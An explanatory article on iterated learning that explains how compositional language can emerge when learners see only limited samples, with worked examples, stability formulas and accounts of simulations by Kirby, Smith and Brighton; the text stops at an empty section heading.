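# Iterated learning and the emergence of compositional language from limited samples

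## What are iterated learning, compositional language and the poverty of the stimulus?

Iterated learning is the process in which one learner's output becomes the next learner's input. A child learns a language by listening to people who learned it the same way, and what the child later says becomes evidence for other children. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, define the process broadly enough to cover any behaviour that individuals learn by observing others who learned it the same way. They count birdsong as a case, since young songbirds learn from older birds' songs. This kind of transmission is rare among communication systems in nature, though.

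In the late 1990s, researchers began to simulate the process on computers to explain compositionality, the property that a phrase's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, illustrates it with the phrase "cyan pentagon", which never occurs in the corpus of books that Google indexes. Readers who know both words still understand it. Not all language works this way ("black spot" has senses that nobody could work out from "black" and "spot"), but enough does for speakers to express an open-ended range of meanings.

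One biological explanation for compositionality is that early humans who could combine words communicated better and left more descendants, so the capacity spread through the population. Iterated learning suggests another explanation, that structure might accumulate in the language as it passes from learner to learner, provided that each learner encounters only part of it.

### How the loop runs

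Smith, Kirby and Brighton (2003), in *Iterated Learning*, describe the simplest version of the model. Each step, or generation, has a single learner, and the sequence of learners forms a chain. One generation runs as follows:

1. The learner observes a set of meaning-signal pairs. A meaning is what there is to express, such as a red circle; a signal is the string that expresses it.
2. From these pairs the learner forms a hypothesis about the language, that is, some mapping from meanings to signals that accounts for the pairs.
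3. The simulation prompts the learner with meanings, possibly including some that the learner has never met, and the learner uses the hypothesis to produce a signal for each.
4. The resulting pairs go to a fresh learner, who begins at step 1.

Learners pass on only their behaviour, not the hypothesis behind it. The next learner has to reconstruct a set of rules from examples and may not arrive at the same one. In Brighton and Kirby's (2006) model, from *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, all the learners start out identical, so any change over the generations is in the language, not the learners.

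The examples also usually cover only part of the language. If the language covers a hundred meanings and the learner observes signals for forty, the learner has to come up with signals for the other sixty. Researchers call this limit on what passes between generations the transmission bottleneck. Brighton and Kirby regard it as unavoidable for a real language, because speakers can express indefinitely many meanings but a learner hears only finitely many utterances.

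In the simple model, learners never talk to one another, so a language is not penalized for failing to distinguish things. Learners also observe the meaning of every signal directly, whereas a child has to infer what a speaker has in mind. Smith, Kirby and Brighton acknowledge that this is an oversimplification and treat direct observation as shorthand for the inference.

### Compositional, holistic and degenerate languages

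Suppose there are only four things to talk about: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. This set of all meanings, called the meaning space, has two features, colour and shape, with two values each. Here are three languages for it.

| Meaning | Compositional | Holistic | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | kamo | vud | kamo |
| red square | katu | nefola | kamo |
| blue circle | pimo | tik | kamo |
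| blue square | pitu | hasm | kamo |

In a compositional language, parts of a signal systematically express parts of its meaning. Here *ka* means red, *pi* means blue, *mo* means circle and *tu* means square. A holistic language gives each meaning its own unrelated signal, so no piece of *tik* means "blue". A degenerate language covers all meanings with one signal, or very few. It is the easiest to learn but nearly useless for communication. Its expressivity, the number of meanings it can distinguish, is one here, compared with four for each of the other two languages.

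With four meanings, the compositional language saves no effort, because a learner must remember four syllables instead of four words. The saving grows with the number of meanings. With ten colours and ten shapes, the learner remembers twenty syllables instead of a hundred words. *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) defines structure by this kind of saving, calling a behaviour systematic when a description of the whole set is shorter than a list of its instances.

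Compositional languages are also rare among possible languages. *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (Smith, Tamariz and Kirby, 2013) uses four meanings and four two-letter signals, which allow 256 languages. Only four of these are compositional by the paper's definition, and four are degenerate. A language picked at random would seldom be either, so the regular appearance of either type in a chain needs explaining.

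### Topographic similarity

Most languages fall between the extremes, so researchers need a score for how compositional they are. The usual score is topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among their signals. In a compositional language, similar meanings should have similar signals.

The distance between two of the four meanings is the number of features on which they differ. The distance between two signals is the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Turning *kamo* into *katu* takes two substitutions, and turning *kamo* into *pitu* takes four.

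Now shuffle the same four words, so that *kamo* means red circle, *pitu* red square, *katu* blue circle and *pimo* blue square. Four meanings make six pairs:

| Pair of meanings | Differing features | Edit distance, ordered words | Edit distance, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 4 | 2 |
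| red square, blue circle | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With the ordered words, the edit distance is always twice the number of differing features, so the correlation is 1. With the shuffled words, the average number of differing features is 4/3 and the average edit distance is 8/3. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from these averages and adding the six products gives −4/3. The squared deviations add up to 4/3 for differing features and 16/3 for edit distance, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 8/3. Dividing −4/3 by 8/3 gives a correlation of −0.5.

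The shuffled vocabulary has some structure despite its negative score. *Ka* still begins both words for circles and *pi* both words for squares; only the endings have become unsystematic. The vocabulary is too small for any shuffle to remove all structure. There are 24 ways to assign these four words to the four meanings. Eight score 1 and the other sixteen score −0.5, but in each of the sixteen some syllable still marks colour or shape. Smith, Tamariz and Kirby had the same problem with their two-letter signals, and had to stipulate that the first letter expresses the first feature before any of their languages could count as holistic.

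The unrelated words in the earlier table, *vud*, *nefola*, *tik* and *hasm*, score about 0.1, close to the 0 that Smith, Kirby and Brighton give for holistic languages. The degenerate language has no score because its edit distances are all zero and a correlation needs variation in both variables.

Smith, Kirby and Brighton already used this correlation in 2003. The name reflects Brighton and Kirby's description of a compositional language as a topographic mapping, which carries neighbouring meanings to neighbouring signals. Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, applied the measure to neural networks that learn to communicate, correlating the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes the measure as widely used in that field. However,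 *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) points out that the score does not map parts of signals to the concepts they express. For example, the shuffled vocabulary's score of −0.5 does not show that *ka* means circle.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists had been arguing about learning from limited samples for decades before anyone simulated it. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, trace the discussion to an observation Noam Chomsky made in 1955. A speaker who has heard a limited set of utterances can produce indefinitely many new ones that other speakers accept, and can reject strings that nobody has ever uttered. Chomsky later named the argument based on this observation the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. According to this argument, experience leaves our knowledge of language far underdetermined, so our biological endowment must account for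 much of it.

The argument is strongest for particular rules. Take the sentence "People believe the dog's owner to be hungry". Its passive is "The dog's owner is believed to be hungry", and no English speaker would say "The dog is believed's owner to be hungry". When one noun phrase contains another, the larger one moves to the front. Most passives that children hear involve simple noun phrases, which are equally consistent with the correct rule and with one that lets either phrase move. An explicit correction would settle the matter, but parents do not correct sentences of this kind. Since children learn the right rule anyway, Lasnik and Lidz conclude that the constraint comes from the learner. They add that this is compatible with a great deal of learning, but that learners never consider certain hypotheses.

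Linguists in Chomsky's tradition call the innate part universal grammar, a set of limits on what a human language can be. Researchers still dispute how much of it is specific to language and whether it is needed at all.

### Turning the argument around

Smith, Kirby and Brighton accept that learners get a poor sample but draw a different conclusion from it. In the example with four meanings, the next learner might hear a word for everything except the blue square. If the language is compositional, the learner has heard *pi* with blue things and *tu* with squares, and can produce *pitu* without ever having heard it. If the language is holistic, the learner can't work out *hasm* from *vud*, *nefola* and *tik*, so must stay silent or make something up, and *hasm* is lost from the chain.

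Holistic words are therefore lost when the sample omits them, while regular ones tend to survive. When a learner generalises a chance regularity, the next learner hears clearer evidence for it. Smith, Kirby and Brighton call compositionality "language's adaptation to stimulus poverty". This adaptation needs no planning, because the patterns that remain after many generations are those that learners could rebuild from fragments. If learners heard every pair, they could preserve a holistic language by memory alone, and this source of pressure towards structure would vanish. Kirby asks what a language needs in order to be acquired, instead of the usual question of what a learner needs in order to acquire it.

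The degenerate language can also be passed on through a small sample. A learner who has heard *kamo* for three things will say *kamo* for the fourth. A small sample alone works against holistic languages but doesn't favour compositional languages over degenerate ones, so something else has to keep the words distinct.

The reversal also answers only part of the linguists' argument. Lasnik and Lidz distinguish two ways a child's input falls short. It covers too few sentences, and it doesn't show which kinds of grammatical representation to use. The bottleneck in the models corresponds to the shortage of sentences. The second problem hardly arises in the models, because the learners receive meanings already divided into features such as colour and shape. The models are therefore directly relevant to why words and phrases have reusable parts, but much less so to the rule for passives. Smith,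 Kirby and Brighton themselves leave a role for biological evolution in explaining where the learners' abilities came from.

### The holistic starting point

Modellers usually start a chain with a random language. This fits a theory that Wray (1998) proposed in *Protolanguage as a holistic system for social interaction*. In that theory, early humans had a protolanguage, a stage before full language, in which each utterance conveyed a complete message and had no internal parts. Andrew Smith (2008), in *Protolanguage reconstructed*, uses one of Wray's invented examples to explain how such a language could have developed parts. *Tebima* means "give that to her" and *kumapi* means "share this with her". By coincidence, both contain *ma* and both messages involve "her". A learner who notices this may conclude that *ma* means "her" and begin to use it in new utterances. The linguist Derek Bickerton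 put forward the rival account, in which speakers began with single words for simple concepts and later strung them together.

The linguist Maggie Tallerman objected that counterexamples would far outnumber such coincidences, since many utterances about "her" would lack *ma*. In *Is a holistic protolanguage a plausible precursor to language?*, Kenny Smith calculated the ratio for utterances that are random strings of ten sounds from an inventory of twenty. His formula gives about two confirming cases for every three counterexamples for a one-sound piece, but over forty counterexamples to each confirming case for a two-sound piece like *ma*. Tallerman is therefore largely right about the numbers. Smith replies that learners tolerate exceptions, as when children acquire the English past tense in *-ed* although "came" and many other verbs lack it. But those children also hear plenty of regular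 verbs, and he leaves open how little evidence a person needs before splitting a phrase into parts.

Later evidence on whether language began as holistic is mixed. Arnon and colleagues report that gestures and vocalisations which begin as wholes break up into reusable parts as people communicate with them and pass them on. This is consistent with a holistic origin, though these people have modern brains. *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* (University of Zurich, 2025) describes call combinations in wild bonobos whose meanings relate to the meanings of the single calls. Smith, Kirby and Brighton had taken the typical view that animal communication is holistic, but the bonobo researchers suggest that the common ancestor of bonobos and humans already combined calls compositionally, at least seven million years ago. If so, a purely holistic stage in human prehistory looks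 less likely. The random starting language is still useful as a test condition because it contains no structure to copy beyond chance coincidences, so any structure that appears later must come from the learners or from the loop.

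## Why would learning from a small sample favour compositional languages?

Regular words survive a small sample better than unrelated ones. Smith and colleagues modelled the share of each kind of language that should survive one step of a chain, and *Compositional syntax from cultural transmission* (2002) develops their model at greater length.

### The quantities in the model

Every meaning is a list of F features, and each feature takes one of V values, so there are V^F possible meanings. For example, if the features are colour, shape and size, with three values each, then F = 3, V = 3 and there are 27 meanings. The world contains N objects, each with one meaning drawn at random, so several objects may share a meaning and some meanings may belong to no object.

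A learner makes R observations. Each time, an object comes up at random and the learner hears the signal for it. The same object can come up twice, so R observations usually cover fewer than R objects. Smith and colleagues measure the bottleneck by the coverage b, the proportion of the N objects that the learner has met at least once. A low b means a tight bottleneck. (Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, restate the model with b = R/N, which gives the same number only if no object comes up twice.)

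### How much can the learner express?

A learner of a holistic language can express a meaning m only after hearing the signal for m, and the chance of that is a sum over x, the number of objects that happen to carry m:

Pr(m observed) = sum, for x from 1 to N, of (chance that exactly x objects carry m) × (chance that at least one of those x objects comes up in R observations)

The second chance is 1 − (1 − x/N)^R. Multiplying by the number of meanings gives the number that the learner can expect to express:

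Eh = Pr(m observed) × V^F

In a compositional language the learner memorises a piece of signal for each feature value, such as *ka* for red. The same sum, with a value v in place of the meaning m, gives the chance of having heard the piece for v. This chance is much higher, because values recur. With 27 meanings, one observation in three involves something red, but only one in 27 involves a small red circle. To express a whole meaning the learner needs the pieces for all F of its values, so

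Ec = Pr(v observed)^F × N_used

where N_used is the number of different meanings that the objects actually carry.

Smith and colleagues call Eh and Ec expressivity, but these count the meanings for which the learner has any signal, even one shared with other meanings. A degenerate language, which uses the same signal for many meanings, can therefore still score highly.

Pairings that the learner cannot express are lost from the chain, so Smith and colleagues take the stability of each language to be proportional to the number of expressible meanings divided by N (Sh for holistic, Sc for compositional), and compare the two:

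S = Sc / (Sc + Sh)

When S is 0.5, both languages survive equally well. When S is 0.75, three times as much of the compositional language survives.

### A worked example

The sums become simple if each of the 27 meanings belongs to exactly one object. The numbers below illustrate the formula and do not come from the 2003 paper. The chance that a particular object never comes up in R observations is (26/27)^R, and the chance that a particular value never comes up is (2/3)^R. So

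Eh = 27 × (1 − (26/27)^R)

Ec = 27 × (1 − (2/3)^R)^3

| Observations (R) | Expected coverage (b) | Expressible meanings, holistic | Expressible meanings, compositional | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 4.6 | 17.7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 8.5 | 25.6 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 14.3 | 27.0 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 0.56 |

After ten observations, the learner of the compositional language has probably heard all nine pieces and can express nearly everything, while the learner of the holistic language knows eight or nine of the 27 words. By forty observations, the holistic learner has largely caught up, and S has dropped to 0.56. The compositional language also has no advantage after a single observation, because one utterance leaves nothing to recombine. In this example, its advantage peaks at about five observations.

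An S of 0.56 gives the compositional language a slight edge in a single generation, and the edge grows as the holistic language's losses compound. With forty observations, each holistic word has a 78% chance of reaching the next learner. Its chance of surviving ten generations is about 8%, so only about two of the original 27 words would be left, while the compositional language would almost certainly be intact.

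Kirby, in *The Evolution of Meaning-space Structure through Iterated Learning*, simulated this kind of decay with 100 objects. Each learner made 50 observations, and speakers could not invent new words. The share of objects that a holistic speaker could name fell to 45% after one generation, 22% after two and zero by the eighth, while a compositional language with eight two-valued features stayed at 100%. Even when each learner made 400 observations, enough to see about 98 of the 100 objects, the holistic share fell to 61% after 50 generations and 31% after 300. S would have been barely above 0.5 in that case. A holistic language needs complete or nearly complete transmission to last.

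### Which meaning spaces give an advantage

Smith and colleagues calculated S for spaces of up to ten features with up to ten values each, at coverages of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The advantage of compositional languages was slight for most spaces at 0.9 and grew as the sample shrank. They admit that this is "to some extent obvious", but the model also shows how large the effect is and how it depends on the meaning space. A tight bottleneck gave a large advantage only in spaces where different meanings share feature values.

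If the 27 meanings differed in only one feature with 27 values, a whole signal would express each value, and hearing one signal would not help a learner with any other. Eh and Ec would then be equal, and S would be 0.5 for any sample. Kirby uses this equivalence to simplify his simulations, treating a holistic language as a compositional language for a meaning space with one feature.

Between these cases, the way the same number of meanings divides into features makes a large difference. Here are 64 meanings, one object each, after 16 observations (again as an illustration, calculated in the same way):

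| Meaning space | Expressible meanings, compositional | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature, 64 values | 14.3 | 0.50 |
| 2 features, 8 values each | 49.8 | 0.78 |
| 3 features, 4 values each | 62.1 | 0.81 |
| 6 features, 2 values each | 64.0 | 0.82 |

Most of the gain comes from having two features instead of one. Still, the formula predicts that languages are most stable when they divide meanings into as many features as possible. This looks wrong, because no natural language describes the world through a long string of yes-or-no distinctions. Kirby found that spaces of two-valued features were highly stable in his simulations too, and asked "why aren't all languages binary?" He suggests that the models need a more realistic account of meaning, and that real speakers are under pressure to keep signals short. A six-feature language needs six pieces in every signal, and the stability formula doesn't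 penalise the extra length.

Smith and colleagues also report that too much structure removes the advantage. If the number of objects stays fixed while the meaning space grows, the objects scatter across it and few of them share any feature value. This is right, but in very sparse spaces the formula makes the compositional advantage negative when it is really close to zero. Take 20 objects in a space of two features with 100 values each, and 20 observations. The formula gives about 12.8 expressible meanings for the holistic language and about 0.3 for the compositional one, yet a learner of the compositional language could at least repeat the dozen or so signals they had heard. The formula undercounts because it averages Pr(v observed) over all 100 values, most of which belong to no object, and multiplies the chances for different features as if they were independent.

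Learners may not take advantage of shared feature values even when they are available. Denamganaï and Walker trained pairs of neural networks to play a guessing game about pictures that varied in two, three or four attributes. Topographic similarity fell as they added attributes, the opposite of what the formula would suggest. The game has no succession of learners, so it doesn't directly test the 2003 model, but it does show that shared feature values don't help much unless the learner is disposed to use them.

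### Does the learner have to find the pieces?

The formula for Ec assumes what Smith and colleagues call "the strongest possible generalization capacity", meaning that a learner who hears *kamo* once for a red circle knows that *ka* means red and *mo* means circle. But a single *kamo* doesn't show where the part for colour ends and the part for shape begins, or whether the word has parts at all. Kirby makes the same assumption, but says that a more realistic learner would probably need more data and would make mistakes in dividing signals into parts.

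We can roughly test how much this matters by requiring the learner to hear each piece at least twice, since a piece has to recur before anyone can notice it. In the example with 27 meanings, ten observations would then let the learner build signals for 19.4 meanings on average, down from 25.6 but still more than twice the memoriser's 8.5. With five observations, the learner could build signals for only 4.2 meanings, against the memoriser's 4.6. So the argument holds for a less capable learner when the sample is moderately small, but not when it is tiny, which is where the ideal learner had its greatest advantage.

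Learners may also fail for reasons that more data wouldn't fix. Smith's *Learning biases and language evolution* compared 81 rules by which a simple network could adjust its connections after each observation. Networks using 18 of these rules could learn a compositional language from complete exposure, but only two rules allowed such a language to survive for 200 generations when each learner encountered about 60% of it. The stability in the formula therefore depends on both the language and the kind of learner.

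### Two endpoints without a path

The calculation compares a perfectly compositional language with a completely holistic one. From this, Smith and colleagues expect compositional languages to emerge more often than holistic ones, and to last longer, when S is above 0.5. The model shows that they would last longer, but the claim that they would emerge more often needs further support, because S describes what happens to a compositional language that already exists. Such languages are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a chain that starts from random words might never come near one, or might pass through half-regular languages that are less stable than either extreme. Smith and colleagues recognise this gap, and in the same paper they also run a neural-network simulation that starts from random words.

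Kirby tried to model the languages between fully holistic and fully compositional while keeping the formula's simplicity. He gave speakers a holistic and a compositional way of describing each of 100 objects, and mapped how one generation of learning changed every mixture of the two. If speakers could not invent signals, every mixture decayed until nobody could say anything, because lost words could not be recovered. When he let speakers invent a signal one time in ten when they had none, every mixture moved towards the fully compositional language.

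So there is no barrier between the two extremes, at least in this model. However, when Kirby's speakers invented a signal, they chose at random between the two kinds of description, so about half of the inventions already had parts that the learner could recognise. The result explains how compositional signals could replace holistic ones once both are in use, but not how speakers who have only whole words start to treat them as made of parts.

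### Why a degenerate language also gets through

The most serious omission is the degenerate language, in which the word for everything is *kamo*. The number of observations needed to learn it depends on the learner. A learner who notices that the word never changes needs only one. A learner who records a separate piece of the word for each feature value, such as *ka* for red and *ka* again for blue, needs exactly as many as for a compositional language. In the 27-meaning example, then, after five observations the degenerate language passes on at least as many of its pairs as the compositional language does (65%), and possibly all of them.

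Ambiguity can also spread from a single mistake. Brighton, Smith and Kirby (2005), in *Language as an evolutionary system*, give an example that is easy to adapt to the four-word vocabulary used earlier. A learner hears *kamo* for a red circle and *katu* for a red square, then, through some slip, hears *kamo* for a blue circle instead of *pimo*. If the learner accepts that one form can have two meanings, they will conclude that *ka* means blue as well as red, and will call the blue square *katu*. The language then has two distinct words instead of four, because the learner generalised the mistake to the blue square, whose word they had never heard. A learner who avoids ambiguity would instead give blue things a new syllable, and the language would still have four distinct words.

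When Brighton and colleagues simulated chains of learners who could generalise but had no bias against ambiguity, the chains ended with a degenerate language that used the same signal for every meaning. In another of their models, the ambiguity did not last. Learners chose the most compact description of what they had heard, and speakers invented random signals for meanings that the description did not cover. Eventually a sample contained too few examples of a shared word, and a speaker invented a new signal for one of the meanings it had covered. Whether a degenerate language lasts therefore depends on how readily learners extend a word to things they have not heard it used for. People seem willing to do this, since some of the first human chains collapsed to a few words.

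Kirby's simulations contain a less extreme version of the same problem. He gave speakers a third option, a crude description with only two features of two values each, so four pieces had to serve for all 100 objects. This language could distinguish at most four kinds of object, but it took over completely in the model because learners needed so little data to acquire it.

He then changed the speakers' task. Each object now appeared in a context of five objects, and speakers rejected any description that failed to distinguish the intended object from the others. The eight-feature language won under this rule. The learners and the number of observations were unchanged, so the different outcome came from the need to discriminate. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) later centred their account on this need in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*,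 where structure results from a trade-off between the compressibility that learning favours and the expressivity that communication requires.

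## How did simulations get from random words to compositional ones?

The stability formula compares two finished languages and leaves out the partly regular ones between them. To test whether a chain of learners can pass through these intermediate languages, modellers programmed the learners, gave the first one random words or no words, and ran the chain for up to several thousand generations. Most chains ended with compositional languages, and the exceptions help to identify which parts of the set-up matter.

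### Rules from shared strings

In *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2001) simulated a chain of learners who work out a grammar from the strings they hear, with no biological evolution, natural selection or reward for successful communication. His *Learning, Bottlenecks and Infinity* describes the procedure in an earlier version of the model, where meanings are statements such as "Heather loves John" and signals are strings of letters without spaces.

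A learner starts with no grammar. On hearing *heatherlovesjohn*, it stores a rule that pairs the whole string with the whole meaning. After each new utterance, it looks for pairs of rules that a more general rule could replace, using two operations:

- **Splitting.** *Heatherlovesjohn* and *heatherlovespeter* differ only in the last name, and so do their meanings. The learner replaces both with a rule for "Heather loves X", which is *heatherloves* plus a piece for X, and a list in which *john* means John and *peter* means Peter.
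- **Merging.** After *marylovesjohn* and *marylovesheather*, the learner has a similar rule for "Mary loves X" with a list of its own. Because *john* means John in both lists, the learner combines them. The two sentence rules now differ only in *heather* and *mary*, so the learner can split them too.

The learner ends up with one rule for "X loves Y" and four names. It has heard four sentences and can produce 16, including odd ones such as "Heather loves Heather".

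These strings were English, so they already had structure for a learner to find. In a chain that starts with no language, speakers have to make up strings, and Kirby's rule for how they do this is important. A speaker with no relevant grammar produces a random string of one to three letters. A speaker whose grammar covers part of the meaning invents only the missing part. Kirby justifies this by arguing that an English speaker who wants to mention an unfamiliar object will coin a noun for it, not a new word for the whole sentence.

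The following example applies these operations to random words made up for illustration. There are six meanings, each combining one of two colours with one of three shapes, and each learner hears words for four of them.

| Generation | Words heard | Rules found | Words for the unheard meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red circle *tok*, red square *tu*, blue circle *gan*, blue triangle *im* | Red words are *t* plus a shape (*ok* circle, *u* square). Blue words stay whole. | red triangle *tef*, blue square *gil* |
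| 2 | red square *tu*, red triangle *tef*, blue circle *gan*, blue square *gil* | Red words are *t* plus a shape (*u* square, *ef* triangle). Blue words are *g* plus a shape (*an* circle, *il* square). | red circle *tan*, blue triangle *gop* |
| 3 | red circle *tan*, red square *tu*, blue circle *gan*, blue triangle *gop* | Every word is a colour (*t* red, *g* blue) plus a shape (*an* circle, *u* square, *op* triangle). | red triangle *top*, blue square *gu* |

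Three coincidences helped here. Two of the original words for red shapes happened to begin with *t*. The first learner had no rule for blue, and its random word for the blue square happened to begin with *g*, like *gan*. The second learner needed an ending for the red circle and happened to choose *an*, which already meant "circle" in *gan*. The third learner could then merge the two lists of shapes without inventing anything.

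Once the first learner had a rule for red, the new word it made for something red also began with *t*. The second learner never heard *tok* but inferred the same rule from *tu* and *tef*.

The example fits its coincidences into three generations, but Kirby's chains ran for 5,000. Each speaker tried to express 50 meanings, which the program picked at random from a set of between 12 and 448. After five generations the grammars were mostly lists. One had 43 rules, many of which paired a single meaning with an arbitrary string such as *ttm* or *eib*. The lists then grew longer, and the number of meanings they could express rose roughly in step. Later, the grammars shrank while the number of expressible meanings rose sharply to the maximum. This took longer with larger sets of meanings. One of the final grammars needed only eleven rules for 100 meanings: a sentence pattern, five words for actions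 and five for participants. Kirby calls this an emergent distinction between nouns and verbs, but the meanings were already divided into actions and participants, so the grammar only had to mirror that division.

The same learners also developed sentences inside sentences when the set of meanings included statements such as "John knows that Mary admires Gavin". *From UG to Universals* (Kirby, Smith and Brighton, 2004) gives examples from one run. Early on, "Mary admires John" was *ldg* and "Mary loves John" was *xkq*. Thousands of generations later they were *gjhftejm* and *gjhftejwp*, with *h* for John, *tej* for Mary, *m* for "admires" and *wp* for "loves". The sentence for "John knows that Mary knows that John admires Gavin" ended with the string for "John admires Gavin". The language could express all of the infinitely many possible meanings.

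The weakness of this model is that Kirby gave the learner built-in operations for splitting strings. Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton (2024) point out in *An iterated learning model of language change that mixes supervised and unsupervised learning* that this makes it hard to tell the effect of those operations from the effect of transmission.

### The shortest description of the data

Kirby's learners are also quick to generalise. Two words that share a letter by accident are enough for a rule. Henry Brighton's learners, which date from around the time of *Compositional syntax from cultural transmission*, generalise only when this gives them a shorter description of what they have heard. They follow the minimum description length principle, which tells a learner with data D to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

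length of H + length of D when described with the help of H

with both lengths in bits. A hypothesis that lists every utterance makes the first term long. One that is too vague is short itself but leaves a lot for the second term to specify.

Brighton and colleagues give an example with three features of two values each, which makes eight meanings. The learner hears six of them:

| Meaning | Signal | Meaning | Signal |
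|---|---|---|---|
| 1,1,1 | *ace* | 1,2,2 | *adf* |
| 1,1,2 | *acf* | 2,1,1 | *bce* |
| 1,2,1 | *ade* | 2,2,2 | *bdf* |

The learner stores the six utterances as a finite-state transducer, a network in which each complete path gives a signal and its meaning. At first, each utterance has its own path. The learner then merges parts of paths, as long as the network still produces all six utterances and the total description gets shorter. In this example, *a* and *b* mark the first feature, *c* and *d* the second, and *e* and *f* the third. The compressed network also contains two paths that the learner never heard, *bcf* for 2,1,2 and *bde* for 2,2,1. If the six words had been random, there would have been almost nothing to merge, and the learner could have expressed only what it had heard.

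Brighton and colleagues tested these learners in a chain with 64 meanings, where each learner heard 32 utterances. Speakers made up a random string for any meaning they had no word for. After 200 generations, learners could compress the language by only about 6%, the same as at the start. The bottleneck was in place and the learners could generalise, but each speaker had heard at most half of the meanings, so random strings replaced at least half of the vocabulary in every generation. Any regularity that arose by chance was soon lost.

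They then changed only how speakers make up words. A speaker now made up a signal only if hearing it while learning would not have lengthened its description of the language. Otherwise, it stayed silent. With this rule, the chain reached a compositional language in two stages. First, the description shrank from about 6,000 bits to about 2,000, while the number of expressible meanings stayed only a little above the initial 22 or so. Words had begun to share parts (for instance, the first letter came to mark one of the features), but not consistently enough for learners to predict new words. In the second stage, the description shrank only a little more, and the number of expressible meanings jumped to all 64.

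Partial structure therefore accumulated before it let learners say any more than they could without it. In this model, a chain can get past the partly structured stage only if speakers invent words that are consistent with the patterns they have already found. This condition seems reasonable for people, but it is a second assumption alongside the bottleneck, and the result depends heavily on it.

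The learners favoured languages with short descriptions, and the language with the shortest description would give each feature value a single letter. The final languages instead had pieces of different lengths, and in one of them every signal contained a *d* that meant nothing. Brighton and colleagues call these imperfections frozen accidents, which are left over from early inventions. A redundant letter does not stop learners from generalising, so the chain passes it on indefinitely.

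### A network without explicit rules

Smith and colleagues used a simpler learner, a network that forms no rules and has no separate procedure for inventing words. It has two sets of nodes. One set stands for meanings and parts of meanings, so a red circle has a node for "red circle", one for "red, any shape" and one for "circle, any colour". The other set does the same for signals, so the signal *ab* has a node for *ab*, one for "*a* in first place" and one for "*b* in second place". Each meaning node is connected to every signal node.

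When the learner observes a pair, all the nodes for that meaning and that signal become active, and each connection changes as follows:

- +1 if the nodes at both ends are active
- −1 if only one of them is active
- 0 if neither is active

To produce a signal, the agent considers every possible signal and every way of dividing the meaning and the signal into matching parts. It gives each division the score

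g = sum over the parts of (share of the meaning that the part specifies) × (weight of the connection between the meaning part and the signal part)

and utters the signal with the highest score. "Red circle" specifies the whole meaning and counts fully, while "red, any shape" specifies one feature of two and counts half.

Suppose that signals have two letters, each *a* or *b*, and that a learner has observed red circle *aa*, red square *ab* and blue circle *ba*. What will it call a blue square? The connection between "blue" and "*b* in first place" has a weight of +1, because the two occurred together once and never apart. The same is true of "square" and "*b* in second place". The connection between "blue" and "*a* in first place" stands at −3, since each of the three observations contained one without the other. Working through all the weights gives these scores:

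| Signal | As a whole word | First letter for colour, second for shape | First letter for shape, second for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| *ab* | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *ba* | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *bb* | 0 | **1** | −2 |

The learner says *bb*, the regular form, which it has never encountered. The parts recur across observations, so their connections strengthen more than those of whole words, without the network applying a rule. For the red circle, which the learner did observe, the division into colour and shape scores 2 and the whole word scores 1.

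The −1 is essential in this example. If mismatches left the weights unchanged, *aa* would score 1 in the last column, because blue has occurred with *a* in second place and square with *a* in first place. It would then tie with *bb*, and the agent might use the word for a red circle for a blue square too. The weight rule is therefore biased against ambiguity, and the same kind of bias stopped other chains from collapsing into degenerate languages.

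Smith and colleagues used this network in chains of agents, with meanings made of three features with five values each. Only some of the 125 possible meanings belonged to objects in the agents' world. In structured environments, these meanings shared as many feature values as possible, while in unstructured environments they were chosen at random. The first agent had no preferences, so its language was random. The study measured compositionality by topographic similarity.

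In 1,000 simulated chains without a bottleneck, each learner observed the signal for every object, and each chain ran until the language stopped changing. Most of the final languages were still holistic. Highly compositional languages were rare and appeared only in structured environments. In the chains that produced them, the random starting language already had a slight tendency to express a feature value with a particular letter, and this tendency spread to other words.

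They then ran 1,000 chains with a coverage of b = 0.4, so that each learner observed signals for 40% of the objects, and stopped them after 50 generations. Highly compositional languages were now common, and more common in structured environments. Running the chains for several hundred more generations gave much the same distribution.

The published comparison varies the number of objects as well as the bottleneck, since the results without a bottleneck come from worlds with few objects and those with one come from worlds with many. More objects mean more shared feature values, which should favour compositional languages even without a bottleneck. The difference is still in the direction that the formula predicts, but its size may be partly due to the number of objects.

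In the individual chains, compositionality rose quickly at first, giving a language that was partly regular and partly idiosyncratic. In the structured environment, this mixture soon gave way to a fully regular language. The same happened more slowly in one unstructured environment. In another, the mixture persisted because few meanings shared values, so irregular words could survive beside the regular ones. Even a fully regular language would lose its structure in one generation if every utterance a learner heard happened to be about the same object.

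### Learning to speak and to understand

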